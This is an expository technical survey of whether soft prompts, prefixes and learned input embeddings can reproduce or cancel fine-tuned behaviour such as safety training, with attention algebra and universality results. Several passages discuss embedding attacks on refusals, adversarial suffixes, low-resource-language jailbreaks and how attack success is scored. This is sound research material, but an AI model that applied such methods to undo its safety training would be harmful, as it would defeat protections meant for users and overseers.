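# How Much Fine-Tuned Behavior Can Be Reproduced or Undone from Embedding Space Alone

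## Changing a model through its weights or through its inputs

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then adapt it to particular uses. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes two ways to adapt it. Fine-tuning continues to adjust the network's parameters, or weights, on chosen examples. Prompting leaves the weights alone and changes the text that the model reads. An intermediate method keeps the weights fixed and uses an optimizer to adjust the numbers that enter the network where words normally go, producing something that works like a prompt but can't be typed as text.

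How much fine-tuning such learned inputs can reproduce or cancel matters most for safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one with public parameters, can feed it any input vectors they like, while users of a model served through an API can normally send only text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting a model by their reversibility, among other criteria: fine-tuning is hard to undo, whereas the effect of a learned input ends when one stops supplying it.

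### From a request to the next token

A tokenizer splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of, say, 4,096 numbers, in a table. Embedding space is the continuous space of all such vectors. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, only 32,000 points in that space correspond to tokens.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. The block multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning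 Work?*, write the contribution of one attention head at position i as

t_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, with A_ij proportional to exp((W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √k),

where x_j is the vector at position j, the three W's are the query, key and value matrices, and k is the length of a query. (They also allow a scaling constant inside the exponential.) In the models that chatbots run on, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

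### Where each method intervenes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight matrix in the model. Training follows the gradient that makes the desired responses more probable, and the resulting update has as many values as the model has weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the update by replacing a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so that their product has the same shape as W but low rank. Only A and B are trainable. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model, and afterwards one can add BA into W and discard the two factors. Both methods update the model's weights, which alters how it processes any request.

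A hard prompt adds ordinary tokens to the request before the embedding lookup, while a soft prompt adds trainable vectors after it. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) place these vectors in front of the request's embeddings and run the frozen model on the combined sequence as if every vector were a token's embedding. They backpropagate the training error through all the layers but update only the added vectors. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) also train vectors at positions in front of the request, but they do so at every layer, replacing what the model would have computed there.

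For a given number of positions in front of the request, every hard prompt is a soft prompt, and every soft prompt can be written as a prefix, but neither converse holds. A soft prompt reproduces a hard prompt when each learned vector is set to the embedding of the corresponding token. Not every soft prompt is a hard prompt, because most vectors are not the embedding of any token. To write a soft prompt as a prefix, one runs the frozen model on it, records what each layer computes at those positions, and installs the recorded vectors. This works because positions at the front never depend on what follows them. Not every prefix can be written as a soft prompt, because a prefix can hold vectors at a deep layer that no input embeddings would lead the model to compute. Petrov and colleagues and Li and Liang give the same ordering.

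In practice, a prefix can perform much better than a soft prompt. When Li and Liang adapted GPT-2 to turn data tables into restaurant descriptions, a full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, while soft prompts of ten and twenty vectors scored 62.2 and 61.9. Weight updates can change the model in more ways than a prefix can, because a prefix cannot alter the relative attention among the request's own tokens.

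### Before, after, or in place of the request

Learned vectors can also go in different places, and their placement affects how to interpret a result. Vectors placed before the request influence both how the model encodes the request and how it responds. Vectors placed after the request can influence only the response, because the model has already encoded the request by then. Li and Liang tested the second placement on the restaurant task and got BLEU scores between 66.7 and 67.9, slightly lower than with the first. An adversarial suffix, a string of ordinary tokens that an attacker finds by optimization, also goes after the request.

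The remaining option is to overwrite the request's own embeddings. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) starts from the embeddings of the user's prompt and adjusts them until a moderation tool rates the model's response as less harmful, without changing the model. The optimization has to start again for each request. It may also get a harmless answer by turning the request into a different one, which would tell us little about whether an input can make a model answer safely in general.

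The same question arises for embedding attacks, which optimize input vectors directly without requiring them to match any token. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) proposed such attacks on refusals and on unlearning. The definition doesn't specify where the vectors are placed, so one has to check each case.

### How many numbers each method can set

The smaller of the two open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 7 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. For a model of this size, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trainable numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains two factors of 4,096 × 8 numbers for each adapted matrix, or 65,536 per matrix. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 32 layers takes 64 matrices, or about 4.2 million trainable numbers.

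| Method | Calculation | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| Prefix, 20 positions, one vector per layer | 32 × 20 × 4,096 | 2,621,440 |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value matrices | 64 × 2 × 4,096 × 8 | 4,194,304 |
| Full fine-tuning | every parameter | about 7 billion |

The prefix figure doubles if one stores a separate key and value at each position, as many implementations do.

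LoRA therefore trains about 51 times as many parameters as the soft prompt. Lengthening the soft prompt to 1,024 vectors would equalize the counts, but it may not improve performance. Hu and colleagues found that performance on GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) fell significantly when soft prompts exceeded 256 vectors or prefixes exceeded 32 positions. They suspect that so many artificial positions move the input too far from the pretraining data. Long prompts also leave less of the context window for the request.

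### What safety training teaches

Older safety training teaches a model to comply with acceptable requests and refuse the rest. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's newer approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. GPT-5 first learned from worked examples to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each response by the product of its helpfulness and safety scores, so a seriously unsafe answer earned nothing however helpful it was. The model thus learns to treat different requests differently, and it can err by answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines the second error, called false refusal, which often results from superficial cues. Safety-trained models do not all share one internal mechanism.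 Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal, separately from any effect of the training data.

### Scoring an attack

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacks judged successful, where the judge may be a person, another language model or a simple text-matching rule. Many studies allow several attempts and count a request as a success if any response is judged successful. This alone can greatly raise the rate. For example, an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

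The choice of judge can matter even more. The simplest rule is keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the responses in several ways. One attack translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, but in 2.7% under a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Many of the responses that keyword matching counted as successes didn't answer the request. Of 50 final responses reviewed from one model, Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

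Keyword matching is a concern for results on learned vectors, because an input that makes a model babble also eliminates its refusal phrases, so the babble can be miscounted as compliance. Keyword matching can also count a response as a refusal when the model apologizes and then complies. Researchers still use it because it is free to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its primary measure over some 215,000 responses, along with a language-model judge.

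Better judges also make mistakes. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) checked six of them against human labels. The best agreed with people on 92.3% of one dataset. On a harder set without explicit refusals, the weakest was right in only 64.7% of the cases it labeled as successes. Small differences between attack success rates from different papers therefore mean very little.

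### Measuring how much of the gap an input closes

An attack success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna's answers to 24% of the harmful requests passed the stricter judge with no attack. An adversarial suffix raised this to 34%, so ten percentage points can be attributed to the suffix.

For comparisons with fine-tuning there is a natural way to build the baseline in. Lester and colleagues wrote that prompt tuning "closes the gap" with full fine-tuning as models grow, and one can turn the phrase into a number:

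gap closed = (score with learned input − score without) / (target score − score without).

In a hypothetical example, a base model refuses 10% of harmful requests and its safety-trained version refuses 90%. Adding a soft prompt to the frozen base model raises its refusal rate to 66%, which closes (66 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 70%, of the gap. The same calculation can measure how far an input undoes safety training, with the safety-trained model as the starting point and the base model as the target.

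The gap closed is only as informative as the score used to calculate it. If another soft prompt made the same base model refuse everything, the gap closed on harmful requests would be 112.5%, even though the model would be useless. A second score, on harmless requests, would reveal the problem. The ratio also becomes unstable when the two models differ little to begin with, and two models with equal scores may still refuse different requests.

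### Three meanings of "can"

People who say that a learned input "can" do what fine-tuning does tend to conflate three claims: that a suitable input exists, that an optimizer finds it, and that it works on requests not used in the search.

Whether an input exists that produces a given behavior depends on the frozen model's weights, so a result for one model need not hold for another. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single learned vector determines the response to any one-token request. But they chose the weights for that purpose, and they distinguish this result from the question of what an input can do to a given pretrained model.

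A search can fail to find a good input even when one exists. Li and Liang found that adjusting a prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting point. They got better results by generating the prefix from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training. This did not enlarge the set of available prefixes. An experiment that finds no working input is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and a proof about the architecture is much stronger evidence.

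Learned inputs can also fail to generalize. When Li and Liang's prefixes were lengthened beyond a certain point, they fit the training data better but did slightly worse on test data. An attack can be tailored to one request or universal, meaning that a single learned input works across many requests, including ones not used to find it. Fine-tuning also has to work across many requests, since the same weights serve all of them. But an attacker who wants one answer from a model on their own computer doesn't need a universal attack, because they can run the search again for the next question.

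## What a prefix changes inside an attention layer

Whether a suitable input exists depends first on what the architecture allows an input to do. Because prefixes can reproduce soft and hard prompts, a limit on prefixes also applies to those prompts. Petrov and colleagues found such a limit by working through the algebra of a prefix in a single attention head.

### Where the attention goes

Take one position i in the request or the response, and write e_j for exp((W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √k), its raw attention to position j. Without a prefix, each attention weight is the raw attention divided by the total:

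A_ij = e_j / Σ_r e_r.

Now put one learned vector s in front. Position i has the same query as before and the other positions have the same keys, so every e_j keeps its value. The only new quantity is the raw attention to the prefix, e_s = exp((W_Q x_i) · (W_K s) / √k), which joins the total:

A′_ij = e_j / (e_s + Σ_r e_r).

If α_i = e_s / (e_s + Σ_r e_r) is the share of attention that the prefix receives, then

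A′_ij = (1 − α_i) A_ij.

A prefix shrinks all the attention weights on the request and the response by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. For example, suppose position i has raw attention 6, 3 and 1 to three tokens, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding a prefix with raw attention 10 doubles the total from 10 to 20, so the weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the prefix receives the remaining 0.50. A stronger prefix would push all three weights closer to zero, but the first token would still get twice as much attention as the second and six times as much as the third.

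Averaging the values under the new weights gives the head's new output:

t′_i = α_i W_V s + (1 − α_i) t_i.

The new output lies on the line between the old output t_i and W_V s, a vector that is the same for every request. The request determines only how far the output moves toward W_V s. A prefix can still act selectively, because if its key matches only some queries, it will shift the output on those requests and barely affect it on the rest.

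Fine-tuning can change the raw attention by changing W_Q and W_K. For example, an update could turn 6, 3 and 1 into 1, 3 and 6, so that the weights become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Fine-tuning can also change what each token contributes to the average by changing W_V. A prefix can do neither in a layer whose other inputs stay the same, as they always do in the first layer. Petrov and colleagues checked this on the first layer of LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta. In the head they plotted, the attention pattern over a test sentence was the same with and without a prefix once they rescaled the weights to sum to one, and the outputs matched the formula.

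Real layers have several heads, and the formula holds for each with its own α. A prefix can therefore nearly suppress one head while leaving another alone. This shifts the balance between heads even though the pattern within each head stays fixed.

Longer prefixes allow more directions of change. With n vectors, the fixed endpoint W_V s becomes a weighted average of n endpoints, and the weights can vary with the request, though in practice they may vary little. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix on GPT-2 to classify emotions. In the first layer, the split of attention among the ten vectors hardly changed between inputs, but in the third layer three positions varied widely. The researchers suspect a conflict between two requirements, since the same vector has to attract attention through its key and set the direction of the shift through its value.

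### Small transformers that sort and count

To test how much the restriction limits a prefix, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits between 0 and 7 into ascending order. It got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix of one vector scored 0%. The attention maps were consistent with the algebra. The original model attended first to the smallest digits, full fine-tuning reversed that order, and the prefix left it unchanged. The algebra doesn't guarantee a score of zero, because the feed-forward network could in principle compute something different from the shifted output.

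A prefix of one vector was enough to select a task the model had already learned. The researchers trained a model with one layer and four heads on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. With a one-vector prefix for the chosen task, accuracy rose to 95% for sorting up, 90% for sorting down, 95% for adding one and 98% for adding two. The attention layer likely prepares all four answers in parallel, with the constant shift determining which one the feed-forward network uses. Consistent with this, the layer's outputs at the end of the input formed a separate cluster for each prefix, but no such clusters without a prefix.

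A prefix could also combine skills. A model with 40 layers and four heads, trained on the same four tasks, had never been trained to sort upward and then add one. With a prefix of 12 vectors, it reached 93% on this task. A prefix of the same length reached only 1% on the "double histogram", which requires counting, a skill that none of the four training tasks involves. The double histogram replaces each number with how many times it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

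The prefix did not fail because it had too few parameters. In a model with four layers and four heads, a rank-1 LoRA with as many parameters as a 12-vector prefix reached 92% on the double histogram, while the prefix reached 0%. The gap was as wide when Petrov and colleagues trained a model to translate 4,921 English words into German with 99.3% accuracy and then tried to switch it to Spanish. A rank-4 LoRA with 66,780 parameters reached 94.8%. A prefix of 66 vectors, with 67,584 parameters and twice as many training steps, reached 0.18%, or about ten words, such as "orbital" and "solar", that English and Spanish share. Both scores are for the words used in training, so they measure memorization, not generalization.

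Together these results suggest that a prefix selects and combines what the model learned in pretraining but adds little that is new. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds a related limit through Bayesian analysis. Some additional experiments by Petrov and colleagues are less clear-cut. Models with 4, 16 and 32 layers all failed to learn the double histogram with prefixes of 10, 50 and 100 vectors. But with 100 vectors, the two larger models reached about 50% on a similar task, which keeps only the numbers that occur at least N times and replaces the rest with zeros. The researchers took this as a hint that combining old skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can learn.

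A model may not need to count to reach that score, though. N is the first number in the sequence. If N is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 7, as in the sorting task, a model could be correct about 60% of the time by copying the sequence when N is 0 or 1 and outputting only zeros when N is 5 or more.

Larger models were often harder to adapt with a prefix than smaller ones, and longer prefixes sometimes did worse than shorter ones. The architecture doesn't forbid success in those cases, so the failures may lie with the optimizer. (The 32-layer results come from one training run each.)

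### From the second layer on

The fixed ratios hold for a layer whose inputs from the request haven't changed. From the second layer on they have changed, because the first layer's outputs have already moved toward W_V s. Petrov and colleagues work out the consequence for two attention layers with nothing between them. Write b for W_V s in the first layer, and H for the product of the second layer's query and key matrices (W_Qᵀ W_K). Before exponentiation, and leaving out the constant 1/√k, the second layer's score between positions i and j is

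(1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) t_i·H t_j + α_i(1 − α_j) b·H t_j + α_j(1 − α_i) t_i·H b + α_i α_j b·H b.

The term t_i·H t_j is the original score, now shrunk. The term b·H t_j is new and depends on the token at position j, so it can raise some tokens above others. Suppose the original scores are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which give the same weights as before, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first layer's prefix receives half the attention at every position, the original scores shrink to a quarter, or 0.45, 0.27 and 0. If the new terms add 1.39 to the third score and nothing to the others, the weights become 0.23, 0.19 and 0.58, so the third token now has the largest weight instead of the smallest.

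A prefix can therefore reorder attention, but only in later layers. Each new term depends on the content of only one position, so a prefix can make a kind of token more prominent in general but cannot introduce a new rule about pairs, such as "attend to the tokens that hold the same number as this one". The double histogram seems to require such a rule. A weight update can change H itself, and so how any two positions match.

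Frozen query and key matrices can't fully explain the prefix's failure, because the LoRA that learned the double histogram modified only the feed-forward layers and left those matrices unchanged too. Any new attention pattern must have come from altered inputs to later layers, which is also how a prefix works. Another difference is that the prefix's share α must lie between 0 and 1, and whatever the prefix adds displaces part of the original output. A rank-1 update also adds a fixed direction in an amount that depends on the input, but that amount can have any size and either sign, and adding it doesn't require shrinking anything else.

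For deep models, the limit is well supported but unproven. Petrov and colleagues called prefix tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in a preprint, but softened this to "potentially less expressive" in the version published at ICLR in 2024. They leave open how far the toy results apply to large language models, and they note that some specially constructed weights would let a prefix approximate any function.

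### Learned vectors after the request

We can treat a soft prompt placed before the request as a prefix because nothing the user writes affects its vectors at any layer. A soft prompt placed after the request can attend to it. Its vectors are fixed when they enter the first layer, but that layer's output at those positions depends on what the user wrote. The soft prompt's keys and values in the second layer therefore depend on it too, so the vector W_V s in the formula is no longer constant.

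A learned vector placed after the request has its own query, which training can shape freely. In a model whose ordinary positions attend mostly to small digits, the added vector might attend mostly to large ones and produce a summary of the request that no other position has computed. Later layers can use this summary to produce the response. The frozen key and value matrices still limit what the vector can pick out.

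Petrov and colleagues therefore exempt soft and hard prompts placed after the request from their limit, and call it an open question whether that placement is more powerful. The limit still covers vectors placed after the request and optimized directly at every layer, because those don't depend on the user's words. Li and Liang tested vectors of this kind between the request and the response, so those vectors' slightly lower scores don't settle the question for soft prompts.

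The exemption weakens one argument about safety training. Petrov and colleagues reason that prompts may be unable to teach a model new harmful behavior, so the success of adversarial prompts indicates that safety training only masks unwanted skills. But the attack they cite uses adversarial suffixes, which come after the request, where their analysis doesn't apply. The conclusion may well be right, but it needs separate evidence, such as the same model showing the skill before safety training.

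### Editing the request's own embeddings

Overwriting the request's embeddings removes the restriction even in the first layer. If an optimizer replaces x_j with x_j + δ_j, the raw attention to position j becomes exp((W_Q x_i) · (W_K (x_j + δ_j)) / √k), which can be larger or smaller than before. In the earlier example, an edit to the third token might raise its raw attention from 1 to 12 while the others stay at 6 and 3, which would make the weights 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57. The edit also changes the token's value and query. Petrov and colleagues mention a result by Likhosherstov and colleagues (2021) that controlling all the input embeddings is enough to make a fixed attention head approximate any sparse attention pattern, in which each position attends to only a few others.

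But such edits serve only one request, and those large enough to reorder attention may turn it into a different one.

A compromise is to learn one vector δ and add it to every embedding of every request. Expanding (W_Q (x_i + δ)) · (W_K (x_j + δ)) gives the original score plus three new terms. Two of them are the same for every j, so they cancel when the softmax normalizes the weights. The third, (W_Q δ) · (W_K x_j), depends on the token at position j, so it can change which tokens receive the most attention. A single shared vector can therefore do in the first layer roughly what a prefix can do only from the second layer on, but it cannot make first-layer attention scores depend on pairs of tokens in a new way.

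### Context as an implicit weight change

A separate line of theory seems to put prompts and weight updates on an equal footing. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the block's feed-forward weights. Let a be the attention layer's output at some position without the prefix, a′ the output with it, and W the first matrix of the feed-forward network. With the prefix, the network computes W a′. It would compute the same thing without the prefix if one replaced W with W + ΔW, where

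ΔW = W(a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), which is exactly the missing part. ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA. Real transformer blocks also add the attention output back in after the feed-forward network, which requires a second correction, to a bias vector. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs of each layer agreed to about one part in a million.

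The catch is that ΔW depends on a, which differs from one position to the next. Suppose that W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, a = (2, 0) and a′ = (2, 1). Then ΔW has one nonzero entry, 0.5, in its lower left corner. At another position, where a = (0, 2), this ΔW has no effect at all, so that position needs its own. Putting the formula for a one-vector prefix into the theorem makes the dependence explicit. For a single head, a′ − a = α(W_V s − a), so

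ΔW = α W(W_V s − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

The values of α and a vary with the request and with every new token of the response, whereas fine-tuning produces one weight update that stays fixed throughout. Dherin and colleagues draw the same distinction and conclude that a fixed weight update cannot in general represent a context exactly.

A single weight update can sometimes approximate the effect of a context on many queries. In one experiment, an update was fitted to as many as 100 queries that shared a context, then tested on 100 others. The approximation improved on the new queries as the number of fitted queries grew. The model was a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, so the result shows that the method works in principle, but not how well it would work on language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem to other token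 positions and to later blocks, where the update still has rank one, and suggests language models as a next step.

The equivalence is limited in two ways. First, for any two nonzero vectors, some rank-one matrix maps one to the other, so the theorem holds even for untrained weights and for recurrent networks in place of attention. It doesn't restrict which outputs a′ a prompt can produce, whereas Petrov and colleagues' algebra does. Second, the theorem shows that a weight update can match the effect of a given prompt. Reproducing fine-tuning with an input requires the reverse, a prompt that matches a given weight update on every request, and the proof doesn't guarantee that one exists.

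Dherin and colleagues ran a more suggestive experiment, in which they fine-tuned the feed-forward weights on the same examples that they had placed in the context. The updates from fine-tuning and the implicit updates from the context pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at a similar rate. This is evidence that examples in a prompt can have some of the same effects as training, at least in a model trained for this kind of problem.

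### Competition inside the softmax

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that fixed attention patterns explain why prefix tuning does poorly on modern models. They plotted the last layer's attention in LLaMA2-7B-Chat for one example from each of two datasets, leaving out the weights on the prefix, and found that prefix tuning had changed the pattern considerably. They also compared tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the original model, using a similarity score for 18th-layer representations that equals 1 when they are identical. LoRA scored 0.998 and a 32-position prefix scored 0.824, so a prefix can evidently change a deep model a great deal and still perform worse than LoRA.

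This is consistent with the algebra, which allows new attention patterns from the second layer on. It is evidence against the idea that prefixes fail because they cannot shift attention at all, but two examples are weak evidence for a claim about attention patterns in general.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to competition for attention instead. If a prefix and a request each have a total raw attention of 10, each gets half the attention. If the request becomes ten times as long and its tokens have the same average raw attention, the prefix's share falls to 10/110, or about 9%. Lengthening the prefix would restore its share but leave less attention for the request. A weight update isn't diluted this way. The problem should grow as models produce longer chains of reasoning, since those tokens compete for attention too.

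Their remedy is to take the prefix out of the softmax. PrefixMemory-Tuning leaves the ordinary attention output intact and adds φ(q_i)ᵀM to it, where q_i is the query at position i, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and M is a trainable matrix. The addition depends on the query and takes nothing away from the request. Wang and colleagues tested it on three classification tasks with one training example per class, averaging accuracy over five trials:

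| Model and task | Prefix tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, emotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% | 45.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, encyclopedia topics | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, dates | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, emotions | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, encyclopedia topics | 82.0% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
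| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, dates | 52.0% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% |

Ordinary prefix tuning came last in every row. On LLaMA2 it did little better than guessing on two of the tasks, which have 28 and 6 possible answers. Part of the deficit may come from the learning rate. Wang and colleagues report a single one for their experiments, and Li and Liang had found prefixes very sensitive to it.

After the redesign, the prefix is also no longer an input, because M sits inside the attention layers. On LLaMA2-7B, the method trains 16.9 million parameters, about as many as a rank-32 LoRA. No sequence of embeddings can replace M in general, and using M requires the same access to the model as a weight update. The method's good results therefore don't carry over to soft prompts, which share attention with everything else in the context.

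## Which behaviors a soft prompt can reach in principle

A prefix cannot rearrange first-layer attention within the request, but this limit doesn't by itself rule out any particular behavior. In the doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) describes trying to strengthen the limit by finding two functions that no single transformer could compute under different prompts. The search failed, and Petrov instead proved that some transformers can approximate every continuous function under a suitable prompt.

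Researchers call this kind of result a universality theorem. In the classical versions, one chooses a network's weights to approximate a given function, whereas in the prompting versions the weights are already fixed and one can choose only the prompt. The implications for real models depend largely on how the theorem's authors chose the fixed weights.

### A lookup table in one vector

In the simplest construction, a single learned vector determines the reply to any one-token request. Petrov and colleagues build this construction from one attention layer with two heads and a small feed-forward network.

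Take a vocabulary of four tokens, numbered 0 to 3, and suppose that the replies to them should be 2, 0, 3 and 1. Dividing each reply by four gives the learned vector, (0.50, 0, 0.75, 0.25). Each token's embedding has a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, so token 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0). When the user sends token 2, the model computes the reply in four steps:

1. One head attends only to the learned vector and copies it. The other attends only to the current position and copies the user's token. The sum is (0.50, 0, 1.75, 0.25).
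2. The feed-forward network subtracts 1 from each entry and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves (0, 0, 0.75, 0).
3. It adds up the entries to get 0.75.
4. The last layer scores each token by how close its number, divided by four, is to 0.75. Token 3 wins, as the table requires.

The vector can select any of the 4⁴ = 256 possible tables, whereas a one-token hard prompt could select at most four. The fixed attention pattern doesn't prevent this, because both heads attend by position, not by content. The vector holds all the information about the task, and the weights only retrieve it. Petrov and colleagues point out that real transformers don't work like this, and that anyone who already had the full table wouldn't need a learning algorithm.

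The construction also needs very precise numbers, whereas real models commonly use 16 bits per number. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each entry has to distinguish 32,000 levels, which takes about 15 bits. For two-token requests, each entry stores a table of 32,000 replies, which takes about 479,000 bits.

Still, a real model can make some use of embeddings that don't correspond to any token. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single learned vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without exhausting the possibilities. This shows that a single vector can produce more outputs than a single token can, but not that it can produce every possible output.

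### Universality with chosen weights

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, use a lookup table on a far larger scale. (They are a different group from the developers of PrefixMemory-Tuning.) They consider Lipschitz functions from sequences of vectors to sequences of vectors, meaning that the output moves by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. Such functions can't jump, so rounding the inputs and outputs to a grid introduces little error and leaves finitely many functions. Wang and colleagues number these functions, encode the chosen function's number in the prompt, and build a "meta-transformer" that maps every combination of function number and input to the right output.

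The number of functions grows very quickly with the dimension of the input and output. If both are single numbers rounded to tenths, there are 10¹⁰ functions, and if both are pairs of such numbers, there are 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰. Petrov objects that the meta-transformer's depth grows exponentially with the dimension, and that a smaller error requires a new, deeper transformer. The weights therefore depend on how much error one accepts.

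Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, avoid this with a single attention head whose weights depend on neither the function nor the error. The input x is a point on a sphere. Each prefix vector stores a location p_k on the sphere and the value f(p_k) that the function should take there. The head then outputs

Σ_k exp(λ x · p_k) f(p_k) / Σ_k exp(λ x · p_k),

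which is an average of the stored values that gives the most weight to locations near x. A larger λ makes the weights fall off more sharply with distance. With enough locations and a large enough λ, the average follows f as closely as one likes. This doesn't violate the attention limit, because the input only has to attend to the right parts of the prefix. For functions of whole sequences, Petrov's thesis gives a version with three attention layers, which first compresses the sequence into a single number.

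When a request is a single token, a prefix can change an attention head's output in a way that no update to that head's weights can reproduce. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that without a prefix, the head must give that token all its attention. Its output is then a linear function of the token's vector plus a constant, whatever the weights are. Almost any prefix makes the output nonlinear. A weight update would have to add the nonlinearity elsewhere, for instance in the feed-forward network.

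The single-head construction may require a very long prefix. Petrov and colleagues prove that a length on the order of ε^−(10+14m+4m²) is enough for an error of ε on an m-dimensional sphere, where m is at least 8. At m = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, or about 6 × 10¹¹³. Training the weights instead typically takes a number of parameters that grows as ε^−m, so halving the error at m = 8 multiplies that number by 256. The bound on prefix length may not be tight, so much shorter prefixes may be enough.

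Hu and colleagues (2025) reduced the transformer size required for universality and built a transformer that can memorize datasets through its prompt. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that the construction needs a prompt longer than 10^(10^640) to store two input-output pairs of size 2. They assumed 768-dimensional vectors, as in the older language model BERT, a target function that never increases distances, and an allowed error of 30, which is about the length of BERT's longest embedded vectors. Such a large allowed error makes the task almost trivial, so the huge prompt length reflects an inefficient construction rather than the difficulty of storing two pairs.

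Other theorems also choose the weights to suit the purpose. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) constructs transformers that approximate smooth functions, and finds that replacing an activation function in the first layer allows shorter prompts. These results don't imply that every transformer is universal, and some clearly aren't. Petrov and colleagues give the example of a feed-forward layer whose weights are all zero. In their simplified architecture, this layer erases the request, and no prefix can restore it.

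### Universality with random weights

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (August 2026), Hsu and Lai study a transformer consisting of an embedding map, one attention head and an output map, all with random, untrained weights. They prove that, with probability one, some soft prompt makes it approximate any given Hölder function to any desired accuracy. A function f is Hölder if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most a constant times ‖x − y‖^α, for some α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition, and smaller values allow rougher functions.

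The proof makes attention imitate a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. Given the values y_i of a function at n known points x_i, the estimator predicts its value at x by averaging the y_i with weights proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²), where h sets how far each point's influence extends. The exponent expands to

x · x_i / h² − ‖x_i‖² / 2h² − ‖x‖² / 2h².

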